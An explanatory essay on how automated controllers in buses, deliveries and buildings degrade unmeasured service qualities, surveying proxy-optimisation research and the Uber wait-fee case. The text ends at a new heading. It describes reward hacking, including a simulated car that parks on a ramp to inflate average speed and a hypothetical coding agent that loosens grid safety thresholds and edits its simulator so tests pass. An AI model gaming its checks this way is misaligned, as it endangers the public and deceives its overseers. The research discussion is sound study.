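# How automated operations erode service qualities that nobody measures, and how operators can detect and limit the loss

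## What automated operations optimise, and which qualities they leave out

Automated operations are services in which software, called the *controller*, makes or recommends routine decisions, such as which streets a bus serves, the order in which a van delivers its parcels, or how warm an office stays. Its designers give it an *objective*, which is a quantity to raise or lower, such as the number of buses in use or the energy a building uses. The people who use the service also care about other properties, called *service qualities*, such as whether a wheelchair user can board or whether the air in a meeting room is fit to breathe. An *unmeasured quality* is a service quality that appears neither in the controller's objective and limits nor in the operator's regular reports. It can get steadily worse while every reported figure improves.

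Controllers of this sort are spreading. APTA (2026), the trade association of American public transport, surveyed 32 of its member agencies, and 47% of respondents were using AI in operations or planning to. The sample is small, and the figure doesn't separate current use from plans. One agency in APTA's material, Prairie Hills Transit in South Dakota, runs paratransit (booked trips for people who cannot use ordinary buses). It now assigns its vehicles and drivers with an AI dispatch system instead of handwritten notes.

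### What a controller does

To plan routes, a planner gives the software the stops, the travel times between them, each bus's capacity and the times by which passengers must arrive. The software then searches for routes that meet those requirements with as few buses as possible. Commercial products do much more. *Optibus Launches AI Agent Designed Specifically for Public Transit Operations* (Haynes, 2026) describes one that drafts timetables, finds qualified drivers for open shifts and suggests responses to disruptions. The route-planning inputs don't include whether a stop has a kerb where a ramp can open unless somebody enters it.

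Delivery routing is classically treated as a travelling salesperson problem, in which the aim is to visit every stop in the least total travel time. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) examines the routes that Amazon drivers actually followed in several US metropolitan areas, and finds that they tend strongly to group stops by zone and work through the zones in an organised way. *Graph Optimization Foundation Model* (2025), which uses the same data, suggests that real sequences may serve aims beyond distance, such as service policies, and may reflect the driver's experience. A plan that shortened the tour by breaking up the zones would count as an improvement, because the score excludes any benefit the drivers had been getting from them.

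A building's controller sets temperatures, valves and fan speeds. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2024) offers a public benchmark with data from 11 North American buildings and scores controllers on a weighted sum of comfort, energy cost and carbon emissions. A perfect comfort score means that every occupied zone stays within its temperature bounds. Goldfeder and colleagues note that the score leaves out indoor air quality, and they propose adding it as a further term or as a limit. Heating or cooling outdoor air takes energy, so a controller that can also move the dampers improves such a score by letting in less outdoor air. Lighting and acoustics get even less attention, although both are standard components of indoor environmental quality. *AI-driven HVAC control optimisation for enhancing energy efficiency and indoor environmental quality* (Otoo, Lu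 and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 143 studies of AI control and found none that dealt with either.

### Fixed rules, optimisers and learned controllers

A *fixed rule* turns a reading into an action the same way every time. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical rule, which is to heat to 69.8 °F (21 °C) from 7 am to 10 pm and to 60 °F otherwise. Early bus control also used fixed rules. Schedulers added spare minutes to the timetable and required buses to leave certain stops on time (*From Observation to Intervention*, 2026).

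A *mathematical optimiser* uses a model of the system to compute the plan that scores best on the objective. The common version in buildings is model predictive control, which forecasts the temperature over the coming hours, works out the cheapest acceptable heating plan, carries out the first step, then repeats the calculation with new readings.

A *learned controller* gets its decision rule from data, usually through reinforcement learning. The software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts to collect more reward. Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao (2025), in *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control*, built one for two Chicago bus routes. It recommends how long to hold a bus at a stop, in steps of 30 seconds, to keep the buses evenly spaced. They trained it in a simulator that follows individual passengers, with a reward based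 on waiting and riding time. They also kept a fixed rule alongside it, which holds the bus for half the difference between the gap behind it and the gap ahead. If the bus in front is 4 minutes ahead and the next one is 10 minutes behind, the rule gives a hold of 3 minutes and both gaps become 7 minutes.

Real systems combine these kinds. In Chicago, a fixed limit meant to prevent long holds and late running capped the learned controller's recommendations, and a human supervisor passed each instruction to the driver.

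All three kinds can lose an unmeasured quality because each acts only on the quantities that people supply. A thermostat is a simple example. *A Unified Python Framework for Direct PPO-based Control of AHUs* (2026) compares four controllers over a simulated day in one building. Under the on/off thermostat, which responds only to temperature, carbon dioxide repeatedly passed 1,300 parts per million, against a safety threshold of 1,000. In a more complex example, *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains traffic signals on a simulated stretch of North Avenue in Atlanta, with a reward based on the total delay of all vehicles. That total leaves out pedestrians and counts a full bus the same as a car with one person in it.

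Some direct evidence suggests that the kind of controller matters less than what its designers specify. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) compared an optimiser and two learned controllers on the same simulated house in Brussels. At the heaviest weighting of comfort in the main comparison, the three differed by at most 2% in energy use. Changing how comfort entered the problem shifted energy use by 7 to 33%. These results come from one simulated heating problem, so the same percentages can't be assumed for buses.

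Learning does add two difficulties of its own. One is that training can turn up options that the designers did not foresee. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as reward hacking: the software earns its reward in an effective but unintended way, often while optimising the objective exactly as specified. Suppose a learned bus controller could change speeds as well as hold buses at stops. Sharp braking and acceleration might keep the gaps beautifully even. *Single Agent Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bus Fleet Control* (2025) excludes speed changes partly for this reason, since rapid ones often conflict with traffic safety rules and make passengers uncomfortable. (An optimiser can surprise its designers too, but an engineer can at least read its model and its list of permitted actions. The decision rule inside a trained neural network is much harder to read.)

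Retraining can also change the controller's behaviour after people have approved it. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tested a constant temperature setting, an optimiser and a learned controller in the same occupied house in Indiana. The learned controller updated its model and priorities every two hours on the first day and every 24 hours after that. The house got quite cold on the first day, and the weight on temperature rose from about zero to one. The weight on heat-pump electricity fell to zero, and the researchers have no clear explanation for this. Most of the other settings were still changing when the month ended, so the controller an inspector examined in the first week would have differed from the one running in the fourth.

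The same trial shows how savings figures can mislead. Compared with the constant setting, the optimiser saved 18.1% of heating energy and the learned controller 20.9%, both with wide margins of error. But the house averaged 19.9 °C under the constant setting, 19.1 °C under the optimiser and 18.3 °C under the learned controller. Adjusting for the lower indoor temperatures reduced the savings to 11.3% and 8.0%, so by that estimate more than half of the learned controller's saving came from a colder house.

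### A bus that leaves too soon

In an invented example, a bus route has a departure every 16 minutes, and a controller tells the drivers when to leave each stop. The operator wants a service that people can rely on. Software needs a number, so the designers choose a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that they use in place of what they really want. Their proxy is the share of departures that are on time. METRO Magazine, a transit trade publication, gives two common definitions of "on time". Both allow a bus to leave up to five minutes late, but one allows no early departures and the other allows a bus to leave up to one minute early.

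One morning a bus reaches a stop six minutes late. Two people get on, and a third, who uses a wheelchair, waits for the ramp. The automated controller times the doors but has no data about the ramp, and after 20 seconds it signals the driver to go. The bus leaves before the third passenger can board and passes its next checkpoint four and a half minutes late, which counts as on time. The passenger waits another 16 minutes, and no record shows that they were there.

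A proxy can fail even when the controller meets it exactly. In the Indiana house, two of the occupants' three discomfort complaints came when the indoor temperature was 18 °C, the temperature they had said they preferred for that time.

A bus that leaves without a wheelchair user saves the time needed for four tasks: getting on and into position, fastening the wheelchair, unfastening it, and getting off. A field study, *Wheeled Mobility Use on Accessible Fixed-Route Transit*, times each task separately, and all of them add to the time a bus spends standing at stops. Transportation Alternatives' commentary *Running and Cycle Time, Redux* puts the total at a good 10 minutes, even for an ordinary manual wheelchair, though this is one practitioner's estimate and only a rough guide to the scale.

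A timetable can absorb such a delay if it contains *slack*, meaning spare time, space or energy in a system. Bus timetables put most of their slack at the end of the line. A scheduling manual from the National Academies Press distinguishes layover time, which is the driver's rest, from recovery time, which helps the next trip leave on time, though schedulers often combine the two. According to METRO Magazine, the old industry standard for recovery time was 10%, or about six minutes in the hour. At that rate, one 10-minute boarding uses up the allowance for an hour and forty minutes. On the many trips when no wheelchair user boards, the recovery time looks like waste, and cutting it helps meet an objective such as "fewer buses".

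The designers could try to protect the third passenger with a *penalty*, a term in the objective that makes a poor outcome costly but still allows the controller to trade it for other gains. The controller would then minimise minutes of lateness plus *w* for every rider it leaves behind. If *w* is 3, leaving one person behind improves the score whenever boarding would add more than three minutes of lateness. If *w* is 30, it hardly ever does. The alternative is a *constraint*, a limit that the controller is designed not to cross whatever the gain: the signal to go stays off while anyone is still boarding. Liebeskind and colleagues set out the general form of each. Write ℓ for the cost at each step and *c* for the size of the violation, which is zero when all is well:

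- Penalty: minimise the expected sum of ℓ + *w·c*.
- Constraint: minimise the expected sum of ℓ, subject to *c* = 0 at every step.

Both formulas work only if somebody has defined *c* and has a way to measure it. Somebody also has to choose the *floor*, the lowest level of a service quality that the operator will accept for any group of users. Here the floor might be that nobody who is at the stop when the bus arrives has to wait for the next one. Penalties and constraints are ways of writing that choice into software.

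An *override* is a separate rule or person that replaces the controller's decision when a limit is near or crossed, such as a driver who is allowed to ignore the signal and lower the ramp. A *guardrail measure* is one that the controller does not optimise but the operator watches to catch harm caused by the optimisation, such as a monthly count of wheelchair users left behind at stops.

### Quiet decline

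If the example runs for a year without any of these protections, punctuality climbs from 82% to 88%. The planners conclude that the timetable had minutes to spare, and they remove some. Buses now run late more easily, so the signal to go cuts short more boardings. The first bus almost always took a waiting wheelchair user at the start of the year, but by the end it leaves half of them behind. This is a *quiet decline*, a gradual fall in an unmeasured quality while the reported measures stay level or improve.

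Plenty of bad service comes from breakdowns or announced cuts, which are easier to notice than the erosion described here. When a ramp motor fails, the failure has a date, a driver reports it and a mechanic fixes it. If the operator announces that the route will run once an hour from March, riders may lose more than they do in the example, but they can read the notice, object and make other plans.

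A trade-off that users accepted is harder to distinguish from a quiet decline. Buses on busy routes tend to bunch because a late bus meets more waiting passengers and falls further behind, while the one after it catches up. *Completion-Aware Cross-Fidelity Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Line Bus Holding* (2026) notes that holding an early bus restores the spacing but adds time for the passengers already on board. Regular riders might well accept this, since most of them will sometimes be waiting at a stop and sometimes be on the held bus. The wheelchair user in the example never benefits. Even if the other 99% of riders approved, the group that bears the loss would not have accepted it, and it would still be a quiet decline if nobody recorded that loss.

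### Why an average hides the loss

Suppose that wheelchair users make up 1% of riders, buses are evenly spaced 16 minutes apart, and riders turn up at random. Everybody then waits 8 minutes on average. If the first bus leaves half of the wheelchair users behind and the second always takes them, their average wait doubles to 8 + ½ × 16 = 16 minutes. The average over all riders rises by 1% of 8 minutes, or 4.8 seconds.

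Quicker departures could easily offset that. If each of the other riders saves five seconds, the overall average falls slightly, and the operator can truthfully report that waits have improved. The 90th-percentile wait, which nine in ten riders do not exceed, helps little because it doesn't show how much longer the remaining tenth wait.

An operator who calculates waits from vehicle positions would miss even the five seconds. In Chicago, Rodriguez and colleagues calculated the average wait from the gaps between buses, as half the mean gap multiplied by 1 + (standard deviation ÷ mean gap)². This is a sensible measure of irregular service. If the gaps on the 16-minute route came to vary with a standard deviation of 8 minutes, the calculated wait would rise from 8 minutes to 10. But the formula assumes that everyone boards the first bus. In the example, buses still arrive every 16 minutes, so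 the calculated wait stays at 8 minutes all year. A separate figure for wheelchair users would show the doubling, but to produce it the operator needs a record of who was waiting and could not board, which a log of vehicle positions does not include.

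## Why improving a measured target wears down an unmeasured quality

In the bus example, the controller made departures punctual by cutting boarding time, which left wheelchair users behind although nobody intended this. The same thing can happen wherever several qualities depend on one limited resource and the objective includes only some of them. Economists worked out much of the reasoning for human workers in 1991, and AI researchers have since extended it to software.

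### Sixty minutes to share out

Suppose a bus operator has 60 minutes a day to divide among three qualities on one route. Time at the end of the line improves punctuality, time at stops lets drivers help people board, and slower running lets them drive smoothly. Each quality is worth the square root of the minutes spent on it, and the value of the service is the sum of the three. Each quality therefore has diminishing returns, with the first minute adding one point and the twentieth adding about 0.11.

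Equal shares of 20 minutes give 3 × √20 = 13.4, the highest possible total. But the operator does not measure smooth driving, so the controller maximises the other two. It gives them 30 minutes each and leaves none for smooth driving. This raises the measured part by 22%, from 8.9 to 11.0, but lowers the total by 18%, from 13.4 to 11.0.

Few services start from a perfect split. The table follows a route that begins with 10 minutes going to waste.

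| Punctuality | Boarding help | Smooth driving | Unused | Measured part | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 7.7 | 12.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 25 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 10.0 | 13.2 |
| 28 | 28 | 4 | 0 | 10.6 | 12.6 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |

The controller makes its first gains by using up slack, so the driving stays as smooth as it was. An operator who reviewed the controller at the second row would be right to be pleased. After that, the controller gains every further minute by driving less smoothly, while the measured part keeps rising as before.

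The damage is also uneven. Halving the time for smooth driving, from 20 minutes to 10, lowers total value by only about 0.25 points, while removing the last 4 minutes lowers it by 1.6. An operator could therefore give up half of the unmeasured quality before the service as a whole felt much worse.

Taking time from an unmeasured quality can still improve the service after the slack runs out. If the route had started with 40 minutes for smooth driving and 10 for each of the others, shifting minutes away from smooth driving would have improved the service until the shares were equal. Some unmeasured qualities are overprovided, so an operator who protects all of them at their current level will protect some waste.

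### The general result

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves a version of this for any number of qualities. It describes the state of the world as *L* attributes, and people want more of each. True value *U* depends on all of them, but the proxy depends on only *J* of them, with *J* < *L*. A function *C* represents the shared resource. A state *s* is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, and raising any attribute raises *C*. (On the bus route, *C* is the total minutes spent, minus 60.) Each attribute also has a minimum value. The software changes the state step by step, within the resource limit, until the proxy reaches its maximum.

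Their first theorem shows that if this process settles at some state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the software could lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

The proof holds however the software searches, so it applies to both mathematical optimisers and learned controllers, provided they push the proxy to its maximum.

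An attribute at its minimum isn't necessarily a disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. People may care little about it, or its minimum may be perfectly tolerable. Their second theorem gives conditions for serious harm. Choose any level of value, however low. Optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually push true value down to that level or below it if two conditions hold:

- For every level *u*, the states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
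- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

They illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two into the proxy. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same thing eventually happens with any other pair of the four.

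The sixty-minute example fits the first theorem but not the second. Minutes can't go below zero, so the value of the service stops falling at 11.0. Many real services have a similar floor. A bus ride can be very rough, but a speed limit and the driver's judgement put some bound on how rough.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the second theorem proves only that optimisation would do great harm if the minimums were low enough, and in a particular case they may not be. Neth also objects that the theorem's compactness condition excludes any scale of value with a worst possible level, although a proxy can plainly do harm on such a scale.

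Neth offers a simpler condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute that the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy must then produce a worse state than today's.

If the bus route spends no time on smooth driving, its best possible total is 11.0. Full optimisation would therefore lower the total of the route in the table, which started at 12.2. A route that spent 10 minutes on each quality and wasted the other 30 would start at only 9.5, so full optimisation would raise its total to 11.0, though it could have reached 13.4. On this reasoning, a narrow objective threatens a well-run service more than a badly run one.

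### Workers with several tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied the same problem in employment, where an employer can measure only some of a worker's duties. In their model, the worker divides limited attention among all the tasks, so a bonus for one draws attention away from the rest. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing.

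Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, while commercial building contracts often do. Home builders often finish late, and the delay can be very disruptive. But Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that homeowners can't easily measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, whereas commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work.

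Suppose a job done without any such care is worthless, however quickly the builder finishes. They prove that, among contracts where pay rises in a straight line with measured performance, the best is then a flat fee with no bonus. A builder on a flat fee will still do some work and doesn't mind how to divide it between speed and care, so the homeowner can ask for both. Even a small bonus for speed moves all of the builder's attention to speed.

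The flat fee has no direct equivalent for software, because an optimiser with nothing to maximise has no basis for choosing one plan over another. The operator can't remove the incentive and rely on goodwill. Another of their results transfers better. It is best to group the easily measured tasks into one job and the others into a second, and to use strong incentives only in the first. On a bus, the controller could manage the spacing while the driver alone decides when boarding is complete. This division would fail if the operator also judged the driver on punctuality.

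*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the 1991 result to AI systems and notes that the structure of their performance measures is unusually transparent. An operator can read the controller's objective and list what is missing, whereas an employer can only guess at everything that motivates a builder. The list is useful because the omissions have predictable effects. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) credits Wang and Huang with a proof that an agent optimising a limited set of measures must under-invest in the qualities those measures omit.

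### Nine proxies in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this idea in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulated settings: highway traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards across these settings, trained controllers on each one, then scored them on a "true" reward that the controllers had never received. They also increased the number of parameters in the controllers' neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

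With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five cases, it fell abruptly when the networks passed a certain size and the controller switched to a different kind of behaviour. The networks were small, ran in simulations and date from 2022, so the proportions are little guide to how often a current commercial system would go wrong, and the individual cases are more instructive.

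In the best-known case, cars join a highway from a ramp. The software controls some of the cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The true aim includes a short average journey time, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger ones stopped their car on the ramp and kept it there. Average speed rose because the highway traffic no longer had to make room. Average journey time also rose, because the stopped car never finished its journey.

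Average speed and average journey time can both rise, as in this invented example. Suppose 20 cars have 10 miles to go. If the last car merges immediately, all 20 travel at 50 mph and arrive in 12 minutes. If it waits on the ramp for an hour, the other 19 travel at 60 mph and arrive in 10 minutes, while the last car takes 70. The wait raises the average speed during that hour from 50 mph to 57, but it also raises the average journey time from 12 minutes to 13. Most drivers would correctly report that their own trips had improved.

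Pan and colleagues sort their nine proxies into three types of error. Counting their results by type is useful for diagnosis, but nine cases are far too few to establish rates.

| Error | What is wrong | Proxies that lowered the true reward | An example in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | The proxy includes the right qualities but misjudges their relative importance | 1 of 4 | Leaving a rider behind costs the controller 3 minutes of lateness when it should cost 30 |
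| Wrong concept | The proxy uses a different quantity from the one people care about | 3 of 4 | The operator calculates waits from the gaps between buses, so riders who could not board disappear |
| Wrong scope | The proxy covers only part of the service | 1 of 1 | A city monitors speeds on highways only, and congestion moves to local streets |

Each type of error needs a different repair. A designer can fix a wrong weight by changing a number, but a wrong concept needs a new measure, and a wrong scope needs the existing measure applied in more places. One system can contain several errors. The Atlanta traffic signals trained on total vehicle delay had a wrong concept, because they counted vehicles when they should have counted people, and a wrong scope, because they left out everyone on foot. Pan and colleagues classed a proxy that ignored a quality altogether as a wrong concept, as when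 one of the pandemic rewards ignored political cost.

A past correlation between the measured and unmeasured qualities protects the unmeasured one less than an operator might expect. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between each proxy and the true reward, and found it negative only for the highway merge with average speed as the proxy. Controllers still lowered the true reward in cases where the correlation was clearly positive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that a correlation among past outcomes doesn't establish that the policy which maximises one quantity also maximises the other. Past timetables, for example, came from planners who were not trying to cut boarding time as far as possible. Correlation is still somewhat informative, since the most highly correlated pairs in the 2022 experiments showed no harm and the negatively correlated ones showed the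 most.

The abrupt falls are a separate concern from quiet decline. They appeared between one network and a larger one, so an operator would be most likely to meet them when installing an upgrade. A bigger network was not the only kind of upgrade that did harm. When the researchers let the traffic controller adjust acceleration in finer steps, the proxy stayed about the same and the true reward fell. (They also built detectors for aberrant controllers, with uneven results.)

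The insulin case complicates the count of five harmful proxies. Its proxy was the patient's health risk, and its "true" reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the avoided hospital visits would have. Many patients would gladly accept that result, which counts as harm only if cost comes first.

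In Riverraid, the researchers gave too little weight to smooth movement. This error did no harm when they used larger networks, but when they trained for longer, the true reward first rose and then fell.

### Why naming every quality is not enough

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding the missing quality to the objective can still fail to solve the problem. The paper assumes that the software's objective includes every attribute people care about, always rewards more of each, and is wrong only in the rates at which it trades one attribute for another.

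They show that if no attribute of a state can rise without another falling, some objective of this kind has that state as its optimum. So if any such state is terrible, some objective that looks complete leads to it. In their example, a restaurant's software correctly tracks both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet its best plan sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

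Including every quality in a plain weighted sum can be worse than leaving one out. Suppose the bus controller's objective now adds 1.1 points for each minute spent on punctuality and 1 point for each minute spent on either of the other two qualities. A minute of punctuality always adds slightly more, so the controller spends all 60 minutes on it. The true value is √60 = 7.7, well below the 11.0 that resulted from ignoring smooth driving.

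If the controller keeps the mistaken weight of 1.1 but applies it to the square roots, it allocates about 22.6 minutes to punctuality and 18.7 to each of the others. The true value is then 13.40, against a maximum of 13.42, so the wrong weight does almost no damage by itself. The earlier damage came from treating the sixtieth minute of punctuality as worth the same as the first. Wrong weights do much less damage when the objective reflects diminishing returns, and setting a minimum for each quality gives some of the same protection when nobody knows how quickly the returns diminish.

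Cross and colleagues also show why a high rate of agreement in testing can mislead. They imagine software that controls two railway switches, with four possible settings between them. It ranks three settings as people would, but scores the fourth highest, even though two trains crash in it. With ten switches there would be 1,024 settings, and software that disagreed with people about only one of them would agree on 99.9%. If the software scores that one setting highest, optimisation will select it. The paper proves that such objectives exist, but does not estimate how often training would produce one.

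Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much designers would have to specify to make a fixed objective safe to give to a highly capable agent. They consider objectives that score only outcomes. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for having few outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

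A designer could rule out that trick after seeing it, but many others would remain. Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound of the form *D*/*p* on the information that a safe objective must contain. *D* grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome to reach if asked for it. Specifying one safe outcome helps little if the agent probably can't reach it, so the objective has to cover many alternatives. For the coding agent, the researchers suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

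The basic theorem assumes that an agent learns nothing about the value of other outcomes from knowing the value of one. A second version lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but the bound can still be very large. Neither version describes a controller that only decides how many seconds to hold a bus, since people can review its few possible actions one by one. The result is more relevant to agents that can rewrite schedules, software or their own tests.

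### Where the argument stops

All these theorems concern software that optimises very hard, but moderate optimisation can be beneficial. Marklund and colleagues prove this too, and call it "Goldilocks' Law". However little information the designer supplies, optimising some proxy to some limited degree improves on the starting point. (The proof assumes a mild condition, roughly that some of the default policies turn out better than others.) In the bus table, the second row shows the right degree. The law doesn't help an operator find where to stop.

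Designers can limit optimisation by keeping the controller's behaviour close to an existing policy or by stopping its training early. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as the *quantiliser*, which picks from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the top one. Ordinary operating limits have a similar effect. The Chicago bus controller could recommend holds only up to a cap, so it could never have delayed the passengers on board very much, whatever its reward.

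Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that every quality uses up some of the shared resource. But one action often improves two qualities together, as in signal studies where pedestrians and drivers both gained. Economists call tasks *substitutes* when effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and *complements* when it makes the other easier, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains. For complements, Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the employer should reward the measured task more strongly instead of paying a flat fee, because the unmeasured task also benefits.

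A small change to the bus example has the same effect. Suppose a driver who helps people board also sees them seated before pulling away, so that each minute of boarding help adds as much to smooth driving as half a minute spent on it directly. Equal shares now give 14.4. If the controller again ignores smooth driving and splits the time 30, 30 and 0, smooth driving still gets the equivalent of 15 minutes, and the total rises to 14.8, whereas the same incomplete objective did harm before.

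So an operator can't use the argument to predict whether a given proxy will do damage. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* summarises earlier research as finding that the gap between proxy and true quality widens as optimisation pressure increases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* takes the more cautious view that the effects depend on the measure, the available choices and the environment, and that stronger optimisation doesn't always reduce the true quality. The four proxies that held up with larger networks in the 2022 experiments support the more cautious view. An operator can still use the theory to identify the qualities most at risk, which are those that the objective omits, that use the same time, space or energy as the things it rewards, and that could fall a long way before anything else stopped the decline.

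### Holding a quality constant or changing the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. In the first, the software must leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any rise in the proxy is then a real gain, provided that the proxy values the named attributes correctly. On the bus route, smooth driving would keep its 20 minutes, and the controller could improve the other two attributes only by using the 10 wasted minutes, so it would stop at 13.4.

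For this remedy to work, somebody must know which attributes were omitted and whether the software is affecting them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this is difficult when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. An operator can freeze a resource more easily than a quality. For example, the operator can forbid the controller to shorten the time allowed for slower running, but the quality may still change if traffic gets worse.

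In the second remedy, people inspect the service at regular intervals, then revise the proxy or switch the software off. They choose which attributes to include in the proxy by *sensitivity*, the value gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute. This is (∂*U*/∂*s*) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*s*), where *U* is value, *C* is resource use and *s* is the attribute.

Frequent inspection alone does not guarantee a good outcome. In the worst case, the software destroys a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice is never to switch it on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that whatever the software takes from an omitted attribute goes to one included in the proxy. Under this assumption, small improvements in the proxy improve true value if the proxy includes the most sensitive attributes. The software must also change things slowly compared with the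 time between inspections.

Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each inspection, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the software holds everything else constant. This process provably approaches the best possible state.

Suppose the operator of the bus route steps in at the third row of the table, where punctuality and boarding help get 25 minutes each, smooth driving gets 10, and the total is 13.16. Smooth driving is now the most sensitive quality. The controller keeps boarding help at 25 minutes and splits the other 35 between punctuality and smooth driving, which gives them 17.5 each and raises the total to 13.37. At the next inspection, boarding help has the most minutes and the lowest sensitivity, so the controller evens out its minutes with those of one of the other two. The total rises to 13.40 and approaches 13.42 with further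 rounds.

Neth objects that this method assumes away the original difficulty, because calculating sensitivities requires the operator to measure every attribute and its contribution to true value. An operator who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Marklund and colleagues also expect continual updating to do better than a fixed objective, since designers can respond to what they see and the software can flag uncertain cases for their input. They leave open when such updating would prevent the worst outcomes.

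Neth suggests a less demanding method, in which operators run the controller on the best available proxy, stop when the service starts getting worse, and try to build a better proxy. This doesn't guarantee the best outcome, but operators need to know only whether the service is improving or declining overall. Even that can be hard to tell, because effects may appear late and changes may have other causes.

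Between the second and third rows of the bus table, total value falls by 2%, which a general survey of rider satisfaction could easily miss. The contribution from smooth driving falls by 29%, from 4.5 to 3.2. Asking riders specifically about braking and jolting would be much more likely to catch the decline at that stage, while most of the value is still there.

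## What deployed transport and delivery systems have shown

The figures that made the bus route easy to judge are rarely available for real services, so evidence tends to come from rider complaints, lawsuits and simulations. The clearest case involves a simple rule.

### Uber's wait-time fee

Uber added a fee to the fare when a passenger took more than two minutes to board an UberX car, or more than five minutes for Uber Black and SUV trips, according to Davalos (2022), in *Uber settles DOJ lawsuit over wait fees that discriminate disabled passengers*. Uber said the fee compensated drivers for their time. The controller was a fixed rule that compared the boarding time with the limit.

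Some passengers cannot board in two minutes. In *United States v. Uber Technologies, Inc.*, the U.S. Department of Justice gives the example of someone who has to take apart a wheelchair or walker and store it in the car. A blind passenger may also need longer to walk safely from the pickup point to the car. The rule charged for the driver's lost minutes regardless of their cause. A fee may persuade a passenger who is still looking for their keys to hurry, but a passenger who is folding a wheelchair just pays more for the same trip, so the service no longer offers equal fares.

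Passengers noticed the problem and complained, and the department then sued, Insurance Journal reports. It filed the suit on 10 November 2021 under Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act, the part that covers private transport companies. Uber asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Title III did not apply to it. The department disputed this in February 2022, and the two sides settled on 18 July, eight months after the suit was filed. The department's summary doesn't give the date of the first fee, so it doesn't show how long passengers had been paying before the government acted.

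The settlement compensated three groups:

- More than 1,000 riders who had complained to Uber about the fees shared $1,738,500.
- Other passengers harmed by the fees shared $500,000.
- More than 65,000 riders who had signed up for a fee waiver qualified for credits worth double the fees they had paid.

For two years, Uber also had to waive the fee for anyone who certified that they, or someone they often travelled with, needed more time because of a disability. Riders without a waiver could get refunds. (The department sued Uber again in 2025.)

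In its defense, Uber said it had long refunded disabled riders who reported being charged, and that before the lawsuit it had started automatically waiving the fee for riders who told it about a disability. It also said the average fee in 2020 was less than 60 cents.

A refund policy like this is a poor way to discover a problem, because the rider has to notice a charge of less than a dollar, know that Uber will refund it, and think it worth asking. About one rider complained for every 65 who later qualified for credits. The ratio is approximate because the settlement defined the two groups differently, but an operator who counted complaints would have badly underestimated how many people were affected.

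The average fee, 60 cents across everyone who paid one, probably understates how much many of the 65,000 riders paid in total. If each had paid one average fee, the double credits would have come to about $78,000, but the department expected them to total hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. A total of $1 million would mean about $15 per rider, or the double refund of roughly 13 average fees. Many of these riders had therefore probably paid repeatedly, or had paid much more than 60 cents at a time.

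The case provides little evidence about optimisation, because the rule never changed in response to results. The rule imposed the whole loss as soon as it applied to a rider, so the loss was hidden but not gradual. The remedy kept the two-minute limit and exempted people from it. Drivers are still paid when riders are late for ordinary reasons, but a disabled rider who has never heard of the waiver still gets the charge and has to ask for the money back.

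### Pedestrians on Mercer Street

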